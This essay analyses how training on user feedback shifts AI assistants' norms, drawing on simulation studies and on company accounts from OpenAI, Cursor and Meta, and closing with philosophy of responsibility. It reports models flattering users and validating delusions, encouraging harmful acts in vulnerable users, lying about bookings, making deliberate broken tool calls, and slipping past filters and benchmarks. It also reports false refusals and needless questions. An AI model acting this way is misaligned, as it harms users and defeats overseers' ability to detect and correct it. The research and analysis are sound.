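The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. In two of the settings, the model stopped mentioning what could go wrong, much as in the warning example. In the therapy setting, the consequences could affect other people, since some users wanted to steal or hurt someone. The model rarely behaved badly before training, but it did so often enough for the feedback to reinforce that behaviour.

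In these first tests, every simulated user rewarded the harmful answer. Williams and colleagues considered this unrealistic for therapy, where many people would value an uncomfortable truth. They therefore gave some users backgrounds that suggested they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and these users rewarded encouragement. The rest had backgrounds that suggested independence, and they rewarded sound advice. Even when the vulnerable users made up only 2% of the total, the model learned to encourage their harmful wishes while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. It also learned to tell the two kinds of user apart when no background described the user as gullible.

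The earlier formula for the best trade-off applies to each request separately, so the majority's preferences don't protect the minority if the conversation contains clues about who is asking. A model can earn the most reward by treating the groups differently. Suppose the assistant in the warning example starts omitting every warning for 2% of users, perhaps car dealers with a recognisable way of writing, and still omits 5% for everyone else. The overall omission rate rises only from 5% to 6.9%. A company that watched the average would see a small change, even though the dealers' customers had lost all protection.

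The researchers tried two ways of preventing the harm. One was to add data from existing safety datasets to each round of training. In the therapy setting, this did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up as much as 75% of the total. This is probably because the safety data contained general examples of good behaviour, while the simulated users' feedback rewarded bad behaviour in one specific situation, so a model could learn to behave badly in that situation and well elsewhere.

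The researchers also had a second model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. They tried several versions, including one that scored harm from 1 to 5 and one that used the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, though no version worked best in every setting. For ticket bookings, it stopped the model from learning to lie about whether bookings had succeeded. The model instead learned to discourage users from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such weather, and the filter rarely caught this. In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the model still learned some harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

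A filter for missing warnings could have the same problem. If it checked for the word "brakes", training might favour an advertisement with a vague line about regular brake maintenance, which would pass the filter without warning the buyer of any fault.

Standard tests also missed much of the change. Models trained on the simulated feedback often scored no worse than the original on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, and when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the scores did not differ. Adding safety data could improve the scores while the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting continued. When a trained model wrote out its reasoning before answering, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

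Williams and colleagues repeated the main result with models from Google's Gemma-2 family with up to 27 billion parameters. Their experiments did not involve real users, partly because it would be unethical to try to make a chatbot encourage drug use in people who are struggling. They point to a study of less serious subject matter by Wen and colleagues (2024), in which training on judgments from real people led models to mislead human evaluators about factual and coding questions.

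The simulation shows what happens if some users reward harmful answers and the conversation reveals who they are. The researchers set the number of such users when they wrote the simulation's instructions, so the results can't show how many exist in practice. They describe the feedback in the risky-advice setting as unrealistic, because users had a good experience whenever they took the harmful step. They also trained each model until its reward stopped rising, while a company might stop much sooner or add opposing rewards. The results are good evidence that a norm can disappear under this kind of feedback, but weak evidence about how often that happens in practice.

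### When preference training barely moved a model's stances

Some evidence suggests that preference training changes norms less easily than this. Bhatia and colleagues, whose subtraction method for measuring drift appeared earlier, compared training on examples with training on preferences in four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, two from the Llama 3 family and two from the Qwen 3 family. They measured the size of each shift and its "drift time", the fraction of training a model needs to come close to its most extreme position. A drift time of 0.1 means that the stance had moved about as far as it ever would by the time a tenth of the training was done.

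Training on example answers moved models' stances quickly. The researchers used two datasets: WildChat, which contains real people's conversations with GPT-3.5, and Alpaca, which contains artificial tasks and answers. Of the relevant answers, 72.3% were neutral in WildChat and 67% were supportive in Alpaca. Models moved toward the stance most common in their training data. The 0.38 increase in neutral answers on immigration, mentioned earlier, came from a Llama model trained on WildChat and had a drift time of only 0.09. The same model trained on Alpaca hardly became more neutral, but its support for immigration rose by 0.15.

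Preference training then changed these stances much less. The researchers applied three common methods to two popular sets of comparisons, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, and concluded that the effect was minimal. This fits their results on abortion, where no stance moved by more than 0.13 with UltraFeedback, better than their results on climate change. Support there rose by 0.20 under PPO, which uses a separate reward model and a KL penalty. It rose by 0.27 under SimPO, which has no reference model, and a shift that large would be serious if it affected warnings about faulty brakes.

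Bhatia and colleagues think this happens because the preferred and rejected answers in these datasets usually take the same stance. The answers differ in length, tone or style, so the comparisons contain little information about values. To test this explanation, they created 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it, and chose which side training would reward. DPO, which learns directly from comparisons without a separate reward model, increased support for immigration by 0.53 when the pairs favoured support. When the pairs favoured opposition, it moved the model only part of the way from its earlier stance towards opposition. SimPO increased support by a smaller amount, 0.15. PPO barely changed the model's stance in either direction, although weakening its KL penalty allowed larger shifts.

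These results are evidence against the view that any preference training readily rewrites a model's norms. For norms to change, the reward signal has to distinguish between answers on the relevant point, and the training method has to let the model move away from its starting point. The results also fit the earlier calculation, since PPO penalised distance from one fixed model, and the stances of the model trained with it on UltraFeedback mostly stopped changing after about a fifth of the training.

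The difference from Williams and colleagues' results is therefore smaller than it first seems. Their simulated users clearly preferred the harmful answer, while the comparisons in standard datasets rarely concerned values at all. The warning example lies between the two. At release, when 5% of answers omit the warning, only about one random pair in ten differs in whether the warning appears, and users choose the answer without it in 57% of those pairs. A reward model would get a weak signal mixed with many differences in style. A single run could easily produce no measurable change, and Bhatia and colleagues didn't test repeated rounds in which the latest model became the new reference.

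Bhatia and colleagues' findings on training examples are less reassuring for companies that use feedback. WildChat was meant to help models follow instructions, but the models trained on it also became more neutral, probably because they learned from recorded conversations with GPT-3.5, which often gave neutral answers or refused to answer. If a company uses ratings to choose which of its assistant's answers become training examples, as Meta did with thumbs up and continued chats, those ratings affect the kind of training that changed models' stances most. Bhatia and colleagues also cite a 2026 post by Engels and colleagues that reports a similar pattern in the safety behaviour of Google's Gemini models, so the strong effect of examples may not be limited to small models or political opinions.

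Results from small models may not hold for the assistants that people use. A larger model may learn selective omissions more easily because it is better at recognising which users want reassurance. But it may also apply a general rule about protecting others more consistently, which would make selective omissions harder to learn. None of these experiments measured which effect is stronger, and none included users whose expectations changed along with the model. The simulated users in the therapy setting kept the same tastes throughout, and could not get used to the encouragement or stop using the chatbot.

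## What has happened in products trained on user feedback?

OpenAI (in two episodes), Cursor and Meta have described what happened when they trained products that people were using. The companies wrote these accounts themselves, so the accounts cover only what somebody noticed and the company was willing to publish.

### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up signal

Between May 2024 and April 2025, OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that focused on its personality and helpfulness. For each one, engineers tested many small adjustments separately and then combined them in a single model. The April 2025 update combined changes in how the model used feedback, in its memory of earlier conversations and in how recent its data was. These changes included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

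The feedback signal was reasonable to try, since a thumbs down usually means something has gone wrong. Each of the changes had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

This can happen even if the scores from each signal stay the same. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering answer 0.2 points below a frank one, and the users' signal scores it 0.3 points above. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight, the flattering answer scores 0.1 points lower overall. If that weight falls to 50%, the flattering answer scores 0.05 points higher, and training makes flattery more common. These numbers are invented, because OpenAI has not published its weights.

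The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT’s ‘annoying’ new personality* (Nolan, 2025) describes a user who told the model that they felt like both "god" and a "prophet" and got enthusiastic encouragement. These changes affect the model's norms as well as its tone, because they alter what it approves of and when it disagrees. They also went against the company's written policy, the Model Spec, which already instructed the assistant not to flatter users or agree with them all the time.

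OpenAI's checks before the launch had mostly gone well. The model did well on prepared test prompts, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. But the A/B test measured thumbs up and down, choices between two answers and patterns of use, which is much the same evidence behind the new reward signal. A model trained to get thumbs up will probably get more of them in a test, whether it is more useful or only more flattering.

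None of OpenAI's pre-deployment tests measured sycophancy, and its safety tests focused on harm that malicious users might do. The only warning came from some of the expert testers who talk to each model before release. They said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though some were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update anyway because the results from users were positive.

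The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Over the weekend, users posted examples of extravagant praise on social media, and by Sunday OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

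There are signs that the problem began before the single update that OpenAI's accounts blame. Nolan quotes a post in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, blamed "the last couple of GPT-4o updates". The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* summarises a New York Times investigation, which found that the new version had won its A/B tests because users returned more often, and that the March version, which OpenAI restored, also had sycophancy problems.

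Users' choices may also have shaped GPT-4o in other ways. The Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google* reported, in a passage quoted by ziyunli, that ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day and that OpenAI trained GPT-4o on which ones they preferred. People involved in the training said the company called this "local user preference optimization", or LUPO.

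These second-hand reports make it plausible that GPT-4o drifted over several rounds, but they don't establish it, because none of them includes measurements of sycophancy before and after each update. OpenAI has since retired the model and, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, says that GPT-5 reduced sycophancy by more than two-thirds from its predecessor's level. If that is right, the rollback removed the most obvious flattery but left a good deal of sycophancy in place.

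### Composer's broken tool calls and extra questions

Cursor's model, Composer, works through tool calls, which are structured requests to other software to read a file, run a command or change code. Cursor trained it on developers' reactions, with a new checkpoint as often as every five hours, and this seems to have improved it. In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, Jackson and colleagues found that its edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often and that users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. The model also developed two behaviors that Cursor did not want.

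On tasks it was likely to fail, Composer began to make invalid tool calls instead of a real attempt. The engineers had been discarding every example that contained an invalid tool call, so those examples never received a negative reward.

Training favours broken calls when real attempts score below zero on average. If the model succeeds at some kind of task one time in five, for example, and gets 1 point for a success and −1 for a failure, its real attempts average −0.6 points, while a broken call adds 0. Jackson and colleagues write that the model "figured out" the trick and broke the calls deliberately, but this can happen without a plan. If the model sometimes makes a broken call by accident, training will make failed attempts rarer without discouraging broken calls, so broken calls will make up a growing share of its responses. Cursor solved the problem by keeping these examples and counting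 them as failures.

The other habit was asking too many questions. Part of the reward depended on the edits that Composer made, so it could avoid losing points for bad code by asking a question instead of editing. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward function never made asking another question worse than getting on with the work. The share of responses with edits would have kept falling steeply if the engineers hadn't noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward function.

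This second habit is close to a change in norms, while the broken calls look more like a failure to do the job. If a developer asks Composer to delete some old customer records, checking which records they mean could prevent a disaster, whereas a question about renaming a variable only wastes time. Whether a model acts or checks first is a matter of when it defers to the user, and Cursor's training was shifting that without anyone having proposed a new policy.

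Developers' reactions supplied the reward in both cases, but there is no sign that developers wanted broken calls or needless questions. Cursor made a mistake in turning their reactions into scores, and engineers could correct it without going against anyone's wishes. In the warning example, the scores accurately reflect what sellers like, so there is no scoring error to correct.

Similar unintended habits also appear when no users are involved. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), by Cursor's research team, describes training in simulated coding environments, where the model began leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments or using only the terminal. The team added rewards to correct such behaviour. Cursor also reports that Composer 2.5, which it trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2, showed unexpected reward hacking, meaning that it earned high scores in ways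 the designers did not intend.

### Meta's less preachy characters

Meta set out to make its chat characters more engaging. It measured breadth, which is how regularly people used the characters during the test week, and depth, which is how much they used them, counting only people who used them at all. Nie and colleagues report that seven of the eight publicly released versions, all except version 12, increased both measures, by up to 8.8% for breadth and 19.4% for depth.

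The characters' behaviour also changed considerably between the first version and the fifteenth.

| Share of answers | Version 1 | Version 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive in sentiment | about 45% | about 60% |
| Preachy in tone | about 25% | under 18% |
| Cooperative | under 60% | over 80% |
| Wrongly refusing a harmless request, on prompts from real users | over 20% | under 5% |

Another language model did most of the classifying, and the percentages depend on how the question is asked, so the direction of the changes is more reliable than the exact figures. On a second measure in the same report, 92.6% of answers fell in the "non-preachy" category, which leaves about 7% rather than 18%.

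The change in refusing and moralising is the largest documented shift in norms among the four cases, but much of it was intentional. Nie and colleagues describe preachiness as a common complaint about AI assistants, and Meta's annotators regularly checked whether an answer was a false refusal. Public feedback also can't explain the changes in the first seven versions, which came before the public launch in July 2024. Even after the launch, annotators' preferences remained the main reward.

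The annotators may not have pulled the characters in a very different direction from the users. In a small study, Nie and colleagues found that predictions of a thumbs up or a continued chat correlated highly with the annotator-based reward model's scores.

They nevertheless decided against using the users' signals as a direct reward, because the signals were biased in several ways. People tend to give a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, where flattery and goodbyes are common, so a reward model trained on thumbs up can learn to give flattery high scores. Nie and colleagues say that this reproduced the problem OpenAI had found in ChatGPT. Users also tend to give their thumbs up to the final answer rather than to an earlier question that clarified what they wanted, so a reward model trained on those ratings scores long answers higher than questions.

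The last bias is the reverse of the one at Cursor, where the reward favoured questions over edits. In both cases, the pressure came from when users reacted and how the company treated unrated answers, not from anything users had said about how often an assistant should ask questions.

Some changes in Meta's characters were unplanned. In one experiment, the engineers removed all emojis from the text before the reward model scored it, so that using them could not directly raise the reward. The average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. Nie and colleagues attribute this to the model imitating the style of the conversation so far, which already contained emojis. The reward may also have favoured a chatty style that tends to come with emojis. Emojis are only a matter of style, but warnings could become rarer in a similar way, even if a company hid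 them from its reward model to protect them.

The comparisons that Meta collected also changed between rounds. Annotators compared answers in recorded conversations, and a reward model trained on data up to September 2024 agreed with them on 72.5% of that month's comparisons but only 57.5% of those from late December. Meta had kept its instructions to annotators consistent, and later reward models remained accurate on the older comparisons, so it seems more likely that the conversations and answers had changed than that the annotators had reversed their views.

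The published measures can't show whether useful warnings disappeared along with the preaching. Suppose 250 of every 1,000 answers count as preachy, and 25 of those contain a warning that somebody needed. If training removes 70 preachy answers regardless of whether they contain a needed warning, about seven needed warnings are lost, and the dashboard counts all 70 removals as improvements. The characters mostly provide entertainment and company, so such warnings may be rare in their answers. But a company that used the same measure for a general assistant could lose warnings like the one about the brakes while its results appeared to improve.

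### How the goblins spread

ChatGPT's use of creature words, described earlier as a change of style, is the best-documented example of a habit that outlasted its cause. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for both words to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. Both words were still rare, and nobody was especially alarmed.

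Users and staff noticed a larger increase with GPT-5.4, and this time the usage data pointed to a cause. The optional "Nerdy" personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so these mentions were about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in others. A general internet trend would have spread them more evenly across personalities.

The other third of the mentions matters more for understanding drift. OpenAI had applied the reward for nerdiness only when the model was instructed to be nerdy. Its engineers tracked the words during training and found that mentions without those instructions rose by nearly the same proportion as mentions with them. The increase was harder to see because it started from a much lower level, but the reward had changed the model's behaviour outside the setting where OpenAI applied it.

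OpenAI adds that such a habit can spread further when engineers reuse a model's own answers as training examples. GPT-5.5's data included reused answers that mentioned goblins and gremlins. Further investigation identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as similar tics, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking then mentioned the creatures less often. OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured them and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, even without the personality. Employees noticed as soon as they tested it in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and the company added an instruction to suppress the habit.

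OpenAI took months to get from first counting uses of the word "goblin" to explaining them, even though the word is easy to search for. Missing warnings are harder to find. A company might reward an optional "salesperson" personality for upbeat advertisements and find, one or two models later, that its ordinary assistant had also become less likely to warn users about a car's brakes. The goblin case doesn't show that norms spread as easily as words, but the two routes involved, shared weights and reused answers, are not specific to vocabulary.

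### How the cases compare

In the warning example, user feedback causes a change in the system's norms that builds up over repeated rounds and that nobody chose. The four cases meet these conditions to different degrees.

| Case | Repeated rounds | User feedback as the cause | Norms affected | Nobody chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Not established: a single update, though earlier ones may have contributed | In part: one of several changes made together | Yes: when to approve and when to disagree | Yes: it went against the Model Spec |
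| Composer | Yes: as often as every five hours | In part: the fault was in turning reactions into rewards | In part: when to act and when to ask | Yes |
| Meta's characters | Yes: 15 versions | In part: annotators' preferences were the main reward | Yes: when to refuse and when to moralise | No: Meta chose engagement as its goal and wanted several of the changes |
| Creature words, GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5 | Yes: several models | No: a reward for a personality | No: style only | Yes |

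No publicly documented case appears to meet all four conditions clearly. GPT-4o would come closest if its sycophancy had grown over several updates and users' ratings or choices had driven the growth. OpenAI may have the data to show whether this happened, but it hasn't published any. Composer's habit of asking questions also comes close, but Cursor does not report how many checkpoints the habit took to develop, and it corrected the reward before the habit went very far.

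The lack of a clear case is only weak evidence that such drift is rare. Companies can report only the changes they notice, and the changes in these accounts (absurd praise, missing edits and too many mentions of goblins) were fairly conspicuous. Most companies also publish little about how they train on feedback. If each case of drift had only a one-in-twenty chance of becoming public, there would be about a 60% chance that none of ten cases had.

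The gap also isn't evidence that drift is common but hidden. The cases support only the narrower claims that a habit nobody wanted can persist through several models, as the goblins did, and that users' ratings can contribute to a change in norms that a company's own tests miss, as they probably did with GPT-4o. We still don't know whether the two happen together in a deployed product, slowly enough to escape notice.

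### Does real use expose faults quickly?

The companies reasonably argue that products in use are safer in one respect than the experiments suggest. In a simulation, a model that exploits a flaw in the reward gets a higher score, and nothing outside the simulation shows that the score is wrong. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users trying to get something done are less forgiving, so each exploit in effect becomes a bug report. OpenAI likewise says that real-world use helps it spot subtle problems, such as changes in tone, that its tests miss. Nie and colleagues call their process "self-correcting" because faults in one version usually shrank within the next few.

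The GPT-4o case partly supports this view. OpenAI's pre-launch tests missed the problem, while the public found it in a weekend. Nolan cites a possible reason from the journalist Kelsey Piper, who guessed that people prefer a flattering answer when they compare two side by side but come to hate the flattery when it is everywhere. If so, ordinary use provides information that a brief comparison can't.

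Meta's record is more mixed. False refusals in its internal test conversations rose above 30% in versions 5 and 6 and later fell to about 20%, but both versions predated the public launch, so the correction began with Meta's annotators and its own measurements. Emoji use is a better example of learning from real use. It became excessive in version 12, engagement also fell, and the team changed its guidelines and training data. In both cases Meta was already counting the behaviour in question, and a process can correct only what somebody measures or complains about.

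Cursor's argument also depends on the user being the one harmed by a fault. Jackson and colleagues say that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it leads by definition to a better model. That is plausible for a coding assistant, because the developer who receives a broken tool call is also the one whose work stops. In the warning example, the seller has nothing to report, and the buyer doesn't know that an assistant was involved.

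Users are also more likely to notice a change when it happens quickly. GPT-4o changed so much in two days that people could compare it with the assistant they had used the week before. In the earlier calculation, the first round raises omissions from 5% to 6.6%. If a car dealer asks for 100 advertisements before the update and 100 after it, about five in the first batch would lack the warning, and six or seven in the second. He is unlikely to notice that increase or the one after the next update. Frequent updates let a company ship a correction within hours, but only after someone has noticed the problem.

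Users may even welcome the fault. According to The Decoder, Altman had begun receiving emails by March 2025, before the April update, from people who said ChatGPT had understood them as nobody had before. In some of the conversations that prompted these emails, the chatbot had been validating delusions.

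## If nobody chose the change, did anybody decide?

People at OpenAI and Cursor made choices that led ChatGPT to flatter people and Composer to ask needless questions, though nobody at either company set out to produce those results. Whether "nobody decided" is true therefore depends on which decision one means.

### The choices behind a drift

Before any drift occurs, somebody decides to train on user feedback and chooses how much weight to give it relative to other signals. Somebody also picks the tests that can stop a release and approves the release itself. A company also leaves many things unmeasured, and these omissions are easy to overlook because they produce no document or result.

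OpenAI's account of the April 2025 update to GPT-4o covers all of these choices. The company added the thumbs-up signal and launched without testing for sycophancy. It did test for hallucination and deception, but used the results more to track progress than to stop releases. Some of its researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work wasn't yet part of the launch process. According to OpenAI, staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". The company writes that it "had a decision to make" after its expert testers raised doubts, and that launching was the wrong call.

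Somebody clearly decided to release GPT-4o, but it is less clear whether anyone decides to release each Composer checkpoint. Jackson and colleagues write that, after the tests, "if the results are good, we deploy the checkpoint". This could mean that an engineer reads the results and approves the release, or that a script compares the scores with fixed thresholds. A new checkpoint every five hours would mean more than 1,700 a year, which is a lot for anyone to review carefully.

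If a script approves the checkpoints, people still made the decision, but they made it before those models existed. Suppose engineers write a rule that blocks a checkpoint if it omits warnings at least two percentage points more often than the last one. Twenty checkpoints in a row could each add 1.5 points and pass, for a total rise of 30 points that the engineers may never have considered.

### One release, several descriptions

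In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe imagines a man moving the handle of a pump. He is moving his arm, pumping water, refilling a house's water supply and poisoning the people who live there. These all describe the same action, and a person can act intentionally under one description but not another. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Oedipus, whose single blow was intentional under the description "striking a man" but unintentional under the description "striking his father".

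In Donald Davidson's example, someone turns on a light and, without knowing it, alerts a burglar. The University of Notre Dame's *Davidson's “Actions, Reasons, and Causes”* explains that only turning on the light was intentional, because the person wanted the light and didn't know about the burglar.

The choices behind the warning example also have more than one true description.

| Choice | How the company would describe it | What else is true of it |
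|---|---|---|
| Train on user feedback | Learn what users find helpful | Learn from the seller but not from the buyer |
| Give that feedback more weight | Make answers more popular | Let the seller's slight preference outweigh the safety reward |
| Pick the tests that can block a release | Catch dangerous answers | Let through answers that lack a warning |
| Release the model | Ship the version users like | Ship the version that warns less often |
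| Leave warnings unmeasured | Spend testing time on known risks | Make a decline in warnings hard to notice |

Anscombe also offers a way to identify a person's purpose. A person can't do one thing in order to bring about another while believing that the other won't happen. OpenAI would have lost its main reason to launch the update if it had believed that the update would not please users, but it would presumably have launched anyway if it had believed that the update would not flatter them. It therefore intended to ship a version that users liked but did not intend to ship one that flattered them, even though the same version did both.

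This doesn't settle who is responsible, because people also answer for things they didn't aim at. Suppose the man at the pump knows the water is poisoned and doesn't care who drinks it, but pumps because it is his job. Poisoning people isn't his purpose, but few would accept "I was only filling the tank" as an excuse. The University of Notre Dame's *Anscombe's Intention* says that to hold people responsible, we need to ask whether they knew, or should have known, that a description was true of what they were doing.

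The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that the idea of acting intentionally under a description is hard to define. It is even harder to apply to companies, because knowledge is spread among their staff. One engineer may know that users give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, while another knows that the new model's training gives ratings more weight, and the manager who approves the launch may know neither.

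### When the question never comes up

Political scientists have studied a similar problem in governments, where important outcomes can persist without anyone voting for them. In *Decisions and Nondecisions*, Bachrach and Baratz (1963) define a decision as a choice among alternative modes of action. They use the term *nondecision-making* for cases where prevailing values, accepted procedures and existing power relations keep a grievance from becoming an issue that somebody has to decide. This differs from deciding not to act, which happens only after the question has come up.

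Their example comes from an earlier study of a small town called Springdale. School administrators there had serious grievances but kept quiet, because they knew that rural values prevailed in the town, that it settled its affairs by unanimous vote and that few of its leaders were professionals. The leaders never rejected the complaints and may not have realised that they were discouraging them.

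The company could ignore the car's buyer in the same way. Suppose that proposals there succeed when they come with numbers, and the available numbers are ratings and return visits. An engineer who is uneasy about missing warnings has no figure to show and may decide not to bring it up. The GPT-4o testers did say that the model felt slightly off, and OpenAI decided to launch it anyway. But nobody explicitly raised sycophancy during the hands-on testing, so OpenAI did not consider whether to launch a model that flattered people.

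Bachrach and Baratz argue that the unspoken grievance and the procedures that suppress it can both be observed, even when the event itself never happens. They also think we can infer intentions from behaviour, as courts do. This helps in judging companies, because what they did after a discovery is easier to establish than what they thought before it. If engineers see on a dashboard that warnings are disappearing and the company keeps the same training for another ten updates, it becomes harder to believe that the loss is still an accident.

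Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, objects that the concept is confused because it doesn't separate covert control from a general bias in how institutions work. In the warning example, a manager who quietly keeps a test for missing warnings off the agenda has chosen to leave the buyer unprotected. If the company's routines simply favour things that are easy to count, the buyer is just as unprotected, but nobody may have chosen that.

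Hacker, writing on social policy, adds that leaving a rule alone can be a political choice. *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State* (Hacker, 2004) uses "drift" to mean a change in what a policy does without much change in the policy itself, usually because circumstances have changed. Drift can be entirely inadvertent, but Hacker argues that much of it in the United States happened because opponents of social programmes blocked the updates that would have kept the programmes effective.

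One of his examples is a 1974 law on workplace benefits, the Employee Retirement Income Security Act. A clause that almost nobody noticed exempted health plans from state regulation if employers financed them directly. Companies rushed to set up such plans, which gave them a reason to defend the exemption, and they could keep it just by blocking changes to the law.

The analogy with AI isn't exact. In Hacker's cases, the rule stays the same while its surroundings change, but retraining changes the model itself. The training recipe and the set of tests do stay the same, and OpenAI's tests are a fairly close parallel. They were aimed mainly at malicious users, so they covered less of what could go wrong as more people came for personal advice, which OpenAI says was not a primary focus at the time. There is no sign that anyone blocked better tests, so this looks like the inadvertent kind of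 drift. It would be closer to the political kind if a team whose ratings had improved resisted a test for missing warnings because it might delay launches.

People can tolerate a small change without choosing the eventual result. *Where did that come from*, in the Journal of Management Studies, describes how institutions can change through small deviations that people tolerate even while trying to preserve the status quo. An employee who accepts a rise in omitted warnings from 5% to 6.6% as normal variation has tolerated one such deviation, but may still want the assistant to keep warning people.

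### Many people or nobody?

Even when the choices are known, it can be hard to say whose they were. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in his work on the responsibility of public officials. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, illustrates it with the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had fallen asleep and left the doors open, someone else had failed to check them, and the designers had not included watertight bulkheads on the car deck or lights that might have helped. Several people were responsible, but it was hard to work out how much each was responsible for.

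Model updates have a similar structure. Imagine five teams that, like OpenAI's engineers, test their adjustments separately before combining them. Each adjustment raises the warning's omission rate by one percentage point, but the tests detect only rises of three points or more. Each team correctly reports that it found no problem, yet the combined model's omission rate is five points higher. None of the teams was careless, and the fault lies with whoever had the job of checking the combination, or with the company if nobody had that job.

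Matthias makes a more radical claim, that sometimes nobody is responsible. In *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004), he argues that people can fairly be held responsible only for what they control, and that manufacturers lose control of machines that keep learning while in use. He imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office building and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. Matthias adds that a machine's surroundings, including its users, gain the influence that its maker loses, which fits an assistant that learns from millions of people's ratings.

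But the argument is weaker for drift than for the lift. A company that runs an assistant on its own servers can examine each new version before deploying it and can restore an earlier one, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in about a day. Matthias is also concerned with individual failures. He accepts that engineers can predict how learning machines behave on average, but says this doesn't settle who is responsible when one lift fails. Drift is a change in average behavior, so a company that knew what its users preferred could have predicted that more sellers would miss out on the warning, even though nobody could have predicted which ones.

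Matthias concedes that a manufacturer may be responsible for selling such lifts without properly advertising their dangers. OpenAI acknowledged a similar failing. It hadn't announced the April update in advance, because it expected the change to be subtle, and its release notes gave too little detail about what had changed.

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* rejects the premise that responsibility requires control. If a driver with epilepsy has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist, most people would hold the driver responsible despite the loss of control, because the driver knew about the risk and chose to drive. On the chapter's account, people are responsible if they helped to cause the outcome, were able to weigh the options and had the relevant knowledge. Ignorance is no excuse if they should have known, as when a driver runs a red light without knowing the rule.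 Even on this account, there may be a responsibility gap when nobody could have foreseen the consequences.

In its examples, the blame falls mostly on the person who uses the machine, such as a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon. In the warning example, the company has this role. The seller who presses thumbs up contributes one rating among millions and probably doesn't know that it could affect what the assistant tells other people.

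The chapter also argues that a gap would not always matter, because engineers can prevent a repeat without blaming anyone. Cursor did roughly this when it changed Composer's reward function. But Cursor had noticed the problem, and a company that isn't looking for missing warnings won't know there is anything to repair.

### What the company could have foreseen

The replies to Matthias suggest grading cases by what people at the company knew or should have known.

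| Grade | What people at the company knew | In the warning example |
|---|---|---|
| Foreseen and accepted | They expected the change or saw it, and went ahead | A test shows omissions at 15%, and the company releases the model because ratings are up |
| Foreseeable but unwatched | They didn't expect it, but a competent developer would have checked | Published research links user ratings to missing warnings, and the company doesn't test for them |
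| Not reasonably foreseeable | They didn't expect it, and a competent developer wouldn't have either | A reward for tidier formatting turns out to reduce warnings, which nobody in the field has seen before |

OpenAI could have foreseen GPT-4o's flattery, since it knew about the risk in general, but it had no launch test for it. The testers' doubts are some evidence that the company foresaw the flattery and accepted it, but they were too vague to show that it knew it was releasing a model that flattered users.

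The first goblins were not reasonably foreseeable, since hardly anyone would expect a reward for nerdiness to produce them. Composer's needless questions don't fit any of the grades well. Jackson and colleagues consider reward hacking an especially serious risk when a model is trained on live use, because it can exploit any step between collecting the data and calculating the reward. They may not have expected this habit, but their monitoring caught it.

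The middle grade is the hardest to judge. One reason to treat it as a decision is that a company chooses what to test, and OpenAI already had researchers working on related problems whose work it could have used in the launch process. Another is that if a company counts as having decided to drop warnings only when it measures the omissions and launches anyway, it can avoid responsibility by not measuring them, even though the buyer is in the same danger.

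On the other hand, a company can't have made a decision about everything it could measure. On Bachrach and Baratz's definition, a decision requires comparing alternatives, and if nobody thought about warnings, nobody compared keeping them with losing them. There are also no reasons for critics to examine, as there would be behind a policy against moralising. If they ask why the assistant stopped mentioning the brakes, the company may only be able to say that it didn't know about the change.

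Neglect is a more accurate name for the middle grade. The company is answerable for deciding to release a model without checking for missing warnings, but it did not decide that sellers should no longer hear about the danger to their buyers. Calling this neglect removes much of the incentive to avoid checking, because neglect is also a fault, though perhaps a lesser one than knowingly accepting the harm.

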